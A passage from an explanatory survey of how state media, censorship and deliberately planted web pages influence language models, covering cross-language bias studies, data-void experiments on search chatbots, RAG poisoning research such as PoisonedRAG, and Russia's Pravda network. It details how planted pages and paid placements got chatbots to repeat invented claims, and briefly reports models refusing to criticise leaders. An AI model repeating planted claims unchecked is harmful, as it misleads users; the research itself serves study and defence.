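The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked. The team used 822 prompts from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in return for sharing them. All the prompts mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The team estimated that 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such prompts, 46 asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 asked for information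 or an opinion.

These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to government scripts. In the third study, general Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable, which suggests that this explains some of the difference, although some of those pages may contain official language that the filter missed. Companies may also train their models to be more careful about political subjects in Chinese.

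Refusals are another possible cause. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board asked ten models from American and Chinese companies to write criticism of political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about five freer ones, though two of the models refused none. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against doing so.

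A model might therefore criticize a government less because it has learned about the country's laws, even if it never learned from the government's articles. But in the fourth study, both versions of a question concerned the same country. A rule tied to the country would affect both answers about equally, unless the model was more cautious in Chinese than in English.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

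For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In such a language, the country's own media probably supply much of a model's training text about the country's politics. The team asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

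The models tended to be more favourable to a country in its own language than in English where the press was less free. The countries in the lowest press-freedom category were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. For the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The team connects this to research showing that competition between news outlets can produce more negative coverage. Both critical journalism in free countries and flattering journalism in unfree ones may therefore contribute to the pattern.

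The result is a correlation and may not be caused by press freedom, because the countries also differ in wealth, political culture, the amount of text they have online and how well models handle their languages. People who admire their government would also write favorably about it without being told to.

The models were not just more positive in certain languages, because the pattern mostly disappeared when the team asked about China and the United States instead. However, answers in the languages of less free countries were still somewhat more favourable to China. The results were similar in nearly every case when the team used Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead of English, or used other measures of media freedom.

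The differences between countries were much smaller for questions about leaders, which fits the theory less well. This was especially true of the Claude models, whose results were close to 50%. Chinese authorities coordinate news about leaders particularly closely, so if other governments do the same, one might expect the largest effects on these questions. The team suggests that Claude avoids judging individual politicians, which is plausible but would also hide any influence on what it says about them.

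Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains all of them. That seems reasonable for China, where they found state media text in training data, showed that it can change a model, and observed the predicted difference in commercial products. For the other 37 countries, they observed only the difference in commercial products.

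### The replication on newer models

The team questioned the commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025. For the paper's publication, they repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the models were in the national language, across 38 countries (apparently the original 37 and China). This means the difference between languages grew very consistently as press freedom fell, but the correlation doesn't show how large the differences are or what causes them.

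All nine models in *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit* improves on the paper's method by using a panel of six models to judge the answers, rather than relying mostly on one judge from the same company as the model under test. It also leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, so refusals can't explain the whole gap, although evasive answers that stop short of refusal would still count.

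The cross-country test leaves refusals out of its results. *Cross-National Audit* reports that GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%. DeepSeek's results therefore cover only the questions it answered, which may not be typical.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both languages, but its Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, which could make it seem less slanted than its American rivals. *Cross-Model Audit* detects this kind of slant by comparing different models' answers in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each combination of model and language a strength s, so that the chance of combination i being judged more favourable than combination j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). DeepSeek V4 Pro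 ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Because the Chinese government regulates DeepSeek directly, it is unclear from this result how much of the slant comes from training text.

Messing also reports that the newer models complete far more state phrases from memory. Larger models tend to memorise more, but *Memorization Evidence* lists changes in method that make the size of the increase uncertain. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 before. The scoring program also now looks for the expected words anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general ones within each model is more reliable, and the models still complete state phrases at least as often.

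### Four models on the war in Ukraine

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether a model trained on more text in a country's language adopts that country's politics. They used Google's open model Gemma 3 and three models built on it. Saiga is intended for Russian speakers, and Lapa and MamayLM are intended for Ukrainian speakers. The researchers asked the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed narratives, such as the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people" and that the killings at Bucha never happened.

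When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly, the reverse of what many people would expect. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the composition of the training data, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than the community a model is meant for.

With only four models and ten narratives, the study can't show which of these differences produced the result. It also concerns fine-tuning, and a developer can fine-tune a model in Russian without using any state media. Still, the result is a reason not to equate Russian text with Kremlin text, which matters for proposals to filter training data by language.

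### Influence without intent

The findings of the six studies could hold even if no one in Beijing had thought about language models. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022 and were meant to influence Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, which would make it bias rather than data poisoning. Their evidence couldn't distinguish the two, because it's impossible to tell from the text alone why it was written.

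A side study of vaccination schedules supports the view that governments can influence models without intending to manipulate anyone. Health ministries publish their schedules widely, in standard wording and in the national language, simply to inform the public. The team asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should get particular doses. The models often gave the American schedule regardless of the language. But where a country's schedule differed from the American one, they were more likely to give the local schedule if a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country.

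The authors expect the same kind of influence from any institution that publishes a lot, repeats its wording and writes in a language with little other text in the training data. They see a future risk that governments that learn of this may start deliberately writing text for models to train on.

### Censorship and missing text

Censorship strengthens the effect by removing competing text. If officials have an article about a local scandal taken down, or a journalist is too afraid to write it, a crawler finds nothing to save. The official account stays online, usually without a paywall, and other sites repeat it in similar words. The training data then contains many copies of one version and few or none of the other. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, only competing text suppressed the false capital cities, so losing such text may matter as much as adding the official account.

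The resulting gap is a data void in the broader sense, with plenty of pages but hardly any independent ones. It depends on the language more than on the subject. English text about Xi Jinping is plentiful and often critical, yet models still answer more favourably in Chinese, so the English text apparently only partly fills the gap.

None of the six studies measures the effect of censorship by itself. The training experiment added state text but did not remove critical text, and the press freedom index reflects both propaganda and suppression. A direct test would be to train two models on the same state text and give only one of them the articles that censors had removed.

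When independent publishers block crawlers, government-controlled media can make up a larger share of training data. Li and colleagues examined English pages from state-funded media in FineWeb, comparing government-controlled outlets with editorially independent ones such as the BBC. The government-controlled share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump began in late 2024 and came mainly from a steep fall in pages from independent outlets, which the team attributes to publishers blocking crawlers. The comparison excludes private newspapers, and the state-funded outlets together make up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl.

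State-funded media make up much more of the web in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues calculated their share of all pages in FineWeb-2:

| Language | Share of pages from state-funded media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
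| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

All of the Norwegian share comes from independent public broadcasters, so a large share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda. The government behind a "controlled" outlet may also be a foreign one. The 2025 list that Li and colleagues used classifies the US Agency for Global Media as "controlled", and the agency's stations include Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which have served Uyghur and Belarusian audiences. Some of the "controlled" text in those languages may therefore criticize Beijing or Minsk.

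A chatbot can also take in the same articles without being trained on them. Li and colleagues gave four models state-funded media articles to read, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. With the articles, the models' English answers agreed less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 set-ups and more in only two. This measure treats Wikipedia as correct, but the models also gave conflicting answers in different languages. Their answers conflicted more when the articles were ones a country published in English for foreign readers than when they were in the country's own language. When the models could draw on articles from every country claiming a territory, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia.

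## Planting pages for chatbots that search the web

The retrieval route is easier to test than the training route, because researchers can experiment on the chatbots people use and get results within weeks. They invent a claim, publish it on a web page, wait for search engines to find the page, and ask the chatbots about it. If an answer mentions a professor who exists only on that page, the researchers know the information came from there.

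Guerra and colleagues published one page for each of 56 harmless inventions, covering all five types of data void, at a total cost of $1,080. They collected 504 answers from three chatbots.

### Inventing 56 data voids

Two members of the team wrote 90 short ideas about business, health, law, politics and technology. To check that each one was a void, the others asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find on the idea and kept it only if the model searched the web and returned little or nothing. They used a looser check for fragmented concepts, because a search for "dual proof login" should find something about two-factor authentication, which it renames. The team rejected "hysteria" as an example of an outdated term because many reliable pages still use it. It also dropped ideas that might harm someone who came across them, such as an invented medical regimen. After three meetings, the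 team had 56 ideas left.

Before publishing anything, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56. It denied the claim in 17 cases and connected the question to something real in the other six. Three of those six answers also contained unsupported claims, so a chatbot can go wrong in a data void even if nobody has planted anything there.

ChatGPT also wrote the pages, which were 700 to 1,000 words long and looked like professional articles. Each contained several "trace markers", invented names, phrases or facts that the team could later look for in answers. The team put 20 pages on a website more than six years old that Google already indexed automatically, 21 on new sites that it submitted to Google by hand, and the last 15 on new sites that it left for search engines to discover.

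The team questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. It wrote a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of each question, which gave 504 answers (56 questions × 3 versions × 3 models). It repeated the questions daily and used the answers from the 25th day after publication, by which time the results were fairly stable. Even then, 14–18% of the voids, depending on the model, had a different result from the day before.

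### Red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow

One of the breaking-news voids used a real event, the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The team needed a claim that sounded connected to the show but that nobody had made, and chose the idea that small aircraft are always red. It had rejected a similar idea, that an invented aircraft outperformed its competitors, because people looking up real aircraft might have found the page.

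The finished page attributed the colour to safety. It described a nonexistent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", in which an invented Professor Benji Nato found that red offers the highest "spectral contrast gain in humid haze". In the neutral version of the question, a user who says they were at the show asks, "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?"

Guerra and colleagues coded each answer as "cited" if it repeated Nato's findings and linked to the page, "used" if it repeated them without a link, "listed" if the page appeared in the list of sources but the answer contained nothing from it, and "absent" if neither the page nor its content appeared. They counted the first three as successes for the planted page. Of the nine answers about red aircraft, six cited the page, two listed it, and one did neither.

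### How often the pages appeared

The planted pages appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. The chatbots cited them in 144 answers, used them without a link in five and only listed them in seven. The 15 pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared. Excluding those 15, the rate was 42.3%, and 33 of the other 41 pages appeared in at least one of their nine answers.

These figures measure whether a page appeared in the chatbot's answer, not whether the chatbot endorsed the page's claim or a reader would have believed it. An answer that cited the page only to cast doubt on it still counted as a success.

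Success rates varied widely by type of void. The rates in this table come from adding up the results the study lists for each void.

| Type of void | Number of voids | Answers in which the page appeared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
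| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a success rate of 31% means odds of 0.31/0.69, or about 0.45. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. The team compared each type of void with the average of all five types, after adjusting for the other things it varied, such as the website and the chatbot.

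Suppose a page of average type had a 31% chance of appearing, which is odds of 0.45. A breaking-news page would have odds of 3.57 × 0.45, or 1.6, which is a chance of about 62%. The odds ratio of 3.57 would therefore only double the chance in this example. A page for a problematic query would have odds of 0.29 × 0.45, or 0.13, which is a chance of about 12%. The odds for breaking news are about 12 times those for a problematic query (3.57 ÷ 0.29).

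Only these two types differed clearly from the average, and the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for breaking news is wide, from about 1.6 to 8.2, because the estimate rests on just ten topics. Results varied widely among those topics. A claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers, while one about a biodegradable plastic made from fungus appeared in one. Guerra and colleagues estimate that unexplained differences between individual voids account for 37% of the variation left after their adjustments.

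The team suggests that breaking-news pages benefit from being recent and tied to a real event, and that conspiratorial questions may set off a chatbot's safeguards. The second idea fits some of the results. A page about a theory that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside never appeared, although it was on the established website. But three milder business theories, such as that investors screen company founders by their DNA, account for 15 of the 19 successes among problematic queries. The team designed its conspiracy theories to avoid existing harmful narratives, so the results offer little evidence about how chatbots treat the Holocaust denial and racist material that gave this type of void its name.

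### The website mattered more than the number of pages

Where the team published a page affected its success more than anything else the team varied. On average, a page on the established website had about five times the odds of success of one on a new site submitted to Google, but the effect differed greatly between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted | All pages |
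|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38.3% | 42.9% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% | 29.8% |

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots, and the overall rates are close. But Gemini picked up pages from the established site about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and pages from the new sites only a third as often. The team's statistical model assumes the website has the same effect for every chatbot, so it can't detect this pattern. Switching chatbots wouldn't protect a user overall, but it might well change which planted pages the user sees. It isn't clear which feature of the established site helped, because the site differed from the others in its age, its incoming links and how Google indexed it.

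People can plant pages without owning an old website if an established platform lets anyone post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied this option with ten AI search services, six Chinese and four American. They first collected 17,211 citations to see which websites each service relied on. Each service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. A typical pair of services shared only six or seven of their top 20 sites.

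The team tested 22 platforms connected with frequently cited sites and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. It then posted about an invented concept on platforms that the services often cited, and eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days. The fastest took 24 hours and the slowest more than five days.

Guerra and colleagues planted only one page per void, so their study can't show what a campaign with many pages would achieve. Liu and colleagues tested larger numbers of posts. They compared posts on frequently cited platforms with similar posts on rarely cited ones, using five pairs of topics that had little competition. Over 20 posts on rarely cited platforms led to fewer citations than a single article on a frequently cited one. On a WordPress site that the team ran itself, even 40 posts produced no citations within a week. Those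 posts may have needed more time, because the chatbots in Guerra and colleagues' experiment did cite pages on new websites, but they had 25 days to find them and Google had already received the addresses.

Businesses already sell this kind of placement. For $14, Liu and colleagues hired a company to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within the hour. Its answer contained the team's markers, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. One purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably manipulate arbitrary answers this way. Their topics, like the red aircraft, had few or no competing pages.

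### Pages written to attract chatbots

The company that Liu and colleagues hired works in generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing and placing web pages so that chatbots will use them. This practice is the successor to search engine optimisation, and most of it is ordinary marketing. Guerra and colleagues wanted to know whether it also helps in a data void.

The researchers first collected 15 page features that earlier work had connected with success or failure, and looked for them in the pages that ChatGPT had retrieved and cited when answering difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics had 2.11 times the odds. Pages stuffed with keywords, an old way to manipulate search engines, had much lower odds. Pages with fluent prose also had lower odds, a surprising result that suggests some of these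 features are signs of something else. For example, a page full of technical terms may do well because it comes from a specialised source that answers the question.

The main experiment gave a cleaner test because the team wrote the pages itself. It put five promising features into 46 of them: technical terms, statistics, citations to outside sources, safety guidance and an early summary. It removed all five from the other ten. Pages with the features did no better. Their odds ratio relative to the average was 0.91, compared with 1.10 for the plain pages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not smaller effects, partly because there were so few plain pages.

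One likely reason is that these techniques are meant to help a page beat its rivals, and a data void has hardly any. But they often fail when there are many rivals too. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested optimisation methods on about 1,900 queries in six subject areas, using small models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the search engine. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, and none of those involved answering questions. The gains also shrank as more websites adopted the same methods.

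Results for shopping are more mixed. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 shopping queries with Amazon listings and tested 15 hand-written sets of instructions for improving the listings. According to the survey, ten had no effect or made the results worse. Instructions refined by a program through trial and error worked considerably better, so a fixed checklist may fail where repeated testing and refinement would succeed. These tests usually start with a fixed set of candidate pages, so they don't show whether a search engine would have found the page at all. That was the hardest step for the pages on new websites.

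### Sceptical questions and warnings

Guerra and colleagues found that the tone of a user's question had only a small effect on whether the planted page appeared. Compared with the average, the odds ratio was 0.77 for sceptical questions and 1.30 for excited ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The wording of the questions had a clearer effect on warnings. The team checked the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page for any expression of doubt about it, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. Forty contained such a warning, and the other 109 (73.2%) did not. Sceptical questions produced warnings most often, and neutral questions least often. Among the answers to sceptical questions that cited or used a planted page, ChatGPT gave a warning in seven of 13 and Gemini in five of 17.

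Together, the two effects make a sceptical tone look more useful than either does alone. The table covers the 168 answers to each version of the questions.

| Wording of the question | Planted page appeared | Page cited or used without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 (33.9%) | 41 (24.4%) |
| Neutral | 52 (31.0%) | 42 (25.0%) |
| Sceptical | 47 (28.0%) | 26 (15.5%) |

A sceptical user was thus about 40% less likely than a neutral one to receive planted material without a warning. The team did not test whether this combined difference could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, the sceptical user would still receive planted material without a warning in about one answer in six.

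When the team added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the page's success rate rose from 31.0% to 38.7%. Someone who spreads an invented term may therefore gain by also teaching people a few related phrases. Asking the chatbot to look for newer discussions raised the overall rate only to 33.9% and didn't change ChatGPT's rate.

Every version of the question contained the planted term or claim, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with users who haven't been primed. It also covers only one model from each company, and newer models may search more thoroughly or warn more often.

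### When accurate pages compete with planted ones

These figures don't measure how much more vulnerable chatbots are in a data void than on a well-covered subject. Guerra and colleagues did not make that comparison because success varied so much between voids that a difference between two subjects could have had many causes. Planting false claims about a subject like vaccines would also have been harder to justify. They did test one heavily covered news story, using a page that paired the Epstein files with a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nail business. The page appeared in one of nine answers, but a single case doesn't establish much.

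Laboratory experiments can make this comparison safely. Researchers build their own collection of documents, add false ones, and have a model answer questions from whatever a retrieval program finds. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, did the best-known early work. Their retrieval program converts the question Q and each text T into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are:

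S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

The k texts with the highest scores go into the model's prompt. A planted text must therefore score high enough to be among them and then lead the model to the false answer.

For each question, Zou and colleagues planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the false answer they had chosen to 97% of the questions. They did this without reading the collection or sending any queries to the retrieval program or the model. The planted texts for one question made up 0.0002% of the collection, but the collection's size offered little protection because the model read only the texts that the retrieval program ranked highest. In the training experiments, too, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share, though for a different reason.

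Five planted texts can fill much of a short list, so this result doesn't show how the model handles good and bad evidence together. Later studies used fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *MIRAGE* (2025) also used a single planted document, but increased the number of documents giving the correct answer from one to five. On a set of biomedical questions, the attack became steadily less successful as correct documents were added, but it continued to work. In one example, the model relied on the planted document because it was more detailed, and discounted a genuine Reuters report as one of several conflicting early accounts.

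*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested two models on questions with retrieved texts that were all accurate, about one third false, about two thirds false, or all false. The models became less accurate as the share of false texts rose, and they often followed the retrieved text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The study used a small set of questions, and its false texts were written for the experiment, but its results agree with those of *MIRAGE* that having accurate texts alongside false ones helps but doesn't solve the problem.

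In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary versions of the internet with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Everything in them was invented, so models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The models had to search, read several articles and combine them to answer 587 questions. In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article at the top of the first page of search results and left everything else unchanged.

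| Model | Correct answers with ordinary results | Correct answers with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models could search and read without limit, but they hardly looked further when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page visits per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool answered 98% of the questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article at the top of the results. The group was small and worked in only one of the four worlds, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the results do show that the evidence needed to reject the false article was available.

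Shah and Ozgur's result seems closer to a worst case for a single planted page, although they call it a lower bound on how vulnerable the models are. They wrote each false article for the exact question, put it in the most prominent position and gave the models no instructions about checking sources. Somebody who plants a page on the real web has to get it to the top of the results, which should be harder when there are more good pages. Shah and Ozgur did not test lower positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the top rank from that of a detailed and convincing article. It does show that accurate pages elsewhere in the results don't protect a model that stops reading too soon.

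### The hot-dog champion

In the best-known public demonstration of 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a joke page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and credited the ranking to an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's records showed practically no searches for the subject, which made it an almost perfect data void.

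Germain also published a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for the topic on Google, and its AI summary named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, an officer Germain had invented. The host's search is a small independent check on the story, but neither of Germain's tests measures how often such pages succeed, because he did not publish dozens of pages and count the failures, which Guerra and colleagues did.

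A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article in which she put herself first in a supposed later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because other blogs and his own BBC article had already repeated it. If he is right, an article that exposed the hoax helped keep it in the chatbot's answers. But this was only one attempt, and the cause could equally have been the timing, the website or the wording of the question.

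### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She planted it in a few blogs and in preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described the clues she left that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and his university doesn't exist. The text includes a statement that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

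Chatbots treated bixonimania, a made-up condition, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine, which cites reporting by *Nature*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. These systems are now more than two years old, so current chatbots may answer differently.

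Unlike the other inventions, bixonimania came up in some chatbots' answers to people who had not used its name. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots began with common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and talked about screens and blue light. A planted term can therefore sometimes reach a user who has not been primed to search for it. The planted pages had attached the new name to ordinary symptoms, and few other conditions matched that combination.

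Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from Common Crawl gets into a model, but she also notes that chatbots take in information from the live web. Readers can't tell from the published answers whether the chatbots got the disease from their training data or from the live web. To find out, somebody would have had to repeat the questions with web search switched off.

Researchers then repeated the false claim in a peer-reviewed paper, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This gave chatbots a more respectable source to find, and Osmanovic Thunström believes it made them more likely to treat the disease as real. The hoax has since become famous enough that bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page, so a chatbot that looks it up today should find plenty of text explaining that it was invented.

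## The campaigns that plant content

Most published reports on real campaigns to plant content concern Russia. Investigators reconstruct these campaigns from domain records, traffic figures and leaked files. They disagree about whether the people behind the campaigns are trying to reach language models.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda sites are the newest part of a larger group that VIGINUM, the French government agency for countering foreign disinformation, named Portal Kombat. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) counted at least 193 sites, which at first carried news about towns in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the network turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. VIGINUM traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on Tigerweb and its founder in 2025,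 according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

Sources date the network differently, partly because they mean different parts of it. DFRLab dates the wider network to 2014. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, gives two starting dates for the Pravda sites, early 2022 and February 2023. These sites used five domains when VIGINUM first described them, 59 domains and subdomains by June 2024, and 182 by February 2025. Many of the addresses redirect to one another, so the American Sunlight Project counted only 97 distinct sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, counted 150. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the 150 are Russian-language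 sites named after regions of Ukraine, so NewsGuard's total probably includes some of the older network.

The sites publish only copied material. Software takes articles from Russian state media such as RT and TASS, along with posts from pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, and translates them into dozens of languages, often poorly. Many of the sites spell BRICS, the group of countries, as "BRIKS", the Russian name in Latin letters.

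The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in January and February 2025. The sites averaged 213.4 articles each, and the team scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. A single Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method would give about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined, so the team considers its estimate too low. Many of these articles are copies of the same stories.

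NewsGuard's researchers then described the number as "3,600,000 articles in 2024" that were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", according to Seed Daily. The sample came from 2025 and measured only what the sites published, so it doesn't support the date or the claim about AI systems.

### The argument that models are the audience

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The sites linked to 67 Telegram channels, with a median of eight subscribers. Only 12 of the network's accounts on X still worked, and none had more than 57 followers. The pages had no search function, pictures overlapped the text, and scrolling sometimes failed.

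In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project argued that a network that publishes so much and does so little to attract readers is probably meant for machines. It called this suspected tactic "LLM grooming". Layout makes no difference to a program that collects web pages. The team contrasted the sites with RT's polished website and with Tenet Media, an American outlet linked to RT, as evidence that Russian propagandists will spend money on a human audience when they want one. It also cited the network's use of search engine optimisation and its start in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

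The report was more cautious than many later accounts of it. It said the network "may" have been built for this purpose, and listed two other motives that could apply at the same time. One was to saturate the web so that people, news sites and encyclopaedias would come across the material. The other was to make claims more believable by showing them to people in several places, since people tend to believe what they have heard before.

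The low traffic is good evidence that the operators don't try very hard to attract visitors. It is weaker evidence that they are trying to reach language models, because low-effort automation could also explain the low traffic. Once a program copies and translates articles, adding another language takes almost no work, and the operators may never have bothered to make the pages readable. The network shows signs of neglect. The Basque site carried nothing specific to Basque communities, and the American Sunlight Project thinks the operators created one set of addresses, for Hungary, Japan and Romania, by mistake.

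The operators may also have wanted the sites to rank high in ordinary search results, or to get around sanctions. DFRLab describes the sites as a way for sanctioned Russian outlets to keep reaching foreign audiences. This would explain why the sites publish only copies, although a site with 955 visits a month does little to get around a ban.

The network already existed in 2014, so it can't have been created in response to ChatGPT, though ChatGPT might be why it grew so much after 2023. The copying would be an inefficient way to influence training, because most developers remove duplicate text. It makes more sense as a way to reach chatbots that search the web, since they might find any of the copies.

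By April 2026, DFRLab was writing that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers. Its search of Common Crawl had shown that crawlers were collecting the pages, but not why Tigerweb published them. A remark by John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, is better evidence of intent. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (quoted in Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). The remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea before the American Sunlight Project named it. But Sadeghi doesn't connect Dougan with Tigerweb, so the remark doesn't establish what the Pravda network is for.

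### Links on Wikipedia

Links from Wikipedia could bring the network readers and crawlers. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 such links, including 922 on Russian Wikipedia, 580 on Ukrainian Wikipedia and 133 on English Wikipedia. Most led to Crimea News, which DFRLab considers the network's first site, rather than to the newer sites with "Pravda" in their names.

DFRLab describes the links as a strategic effort to shape the historical record, but the data don't show who added them or why. In the Ukrainian edition, articles citing the network covered subjects such as Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operator would probably not want to publicise. An editor who needed a source for an event in a small occupied town may have found few others. In that case, the network would have benefited from a data void without anyone planting links.

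A link doesn't always mean approval. DFRLab and CheckFirst also examined 153 Community Notes, short corrections that users attach to posts on X, and found that most of those citing the network did so to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origins. A program that only counts links might still treat these links as a sign of the site's importance.

### The Social Design Agency files

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency contain more direct evidence of intent. The agency is a Moscow company that runs influence campaigns for the Russian government, and the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned it. Hackers published the files in May 2026, and the Armenian Fact Investigation Platform reported on them first. Baker and Bengani (2026) then examined 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026 for the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

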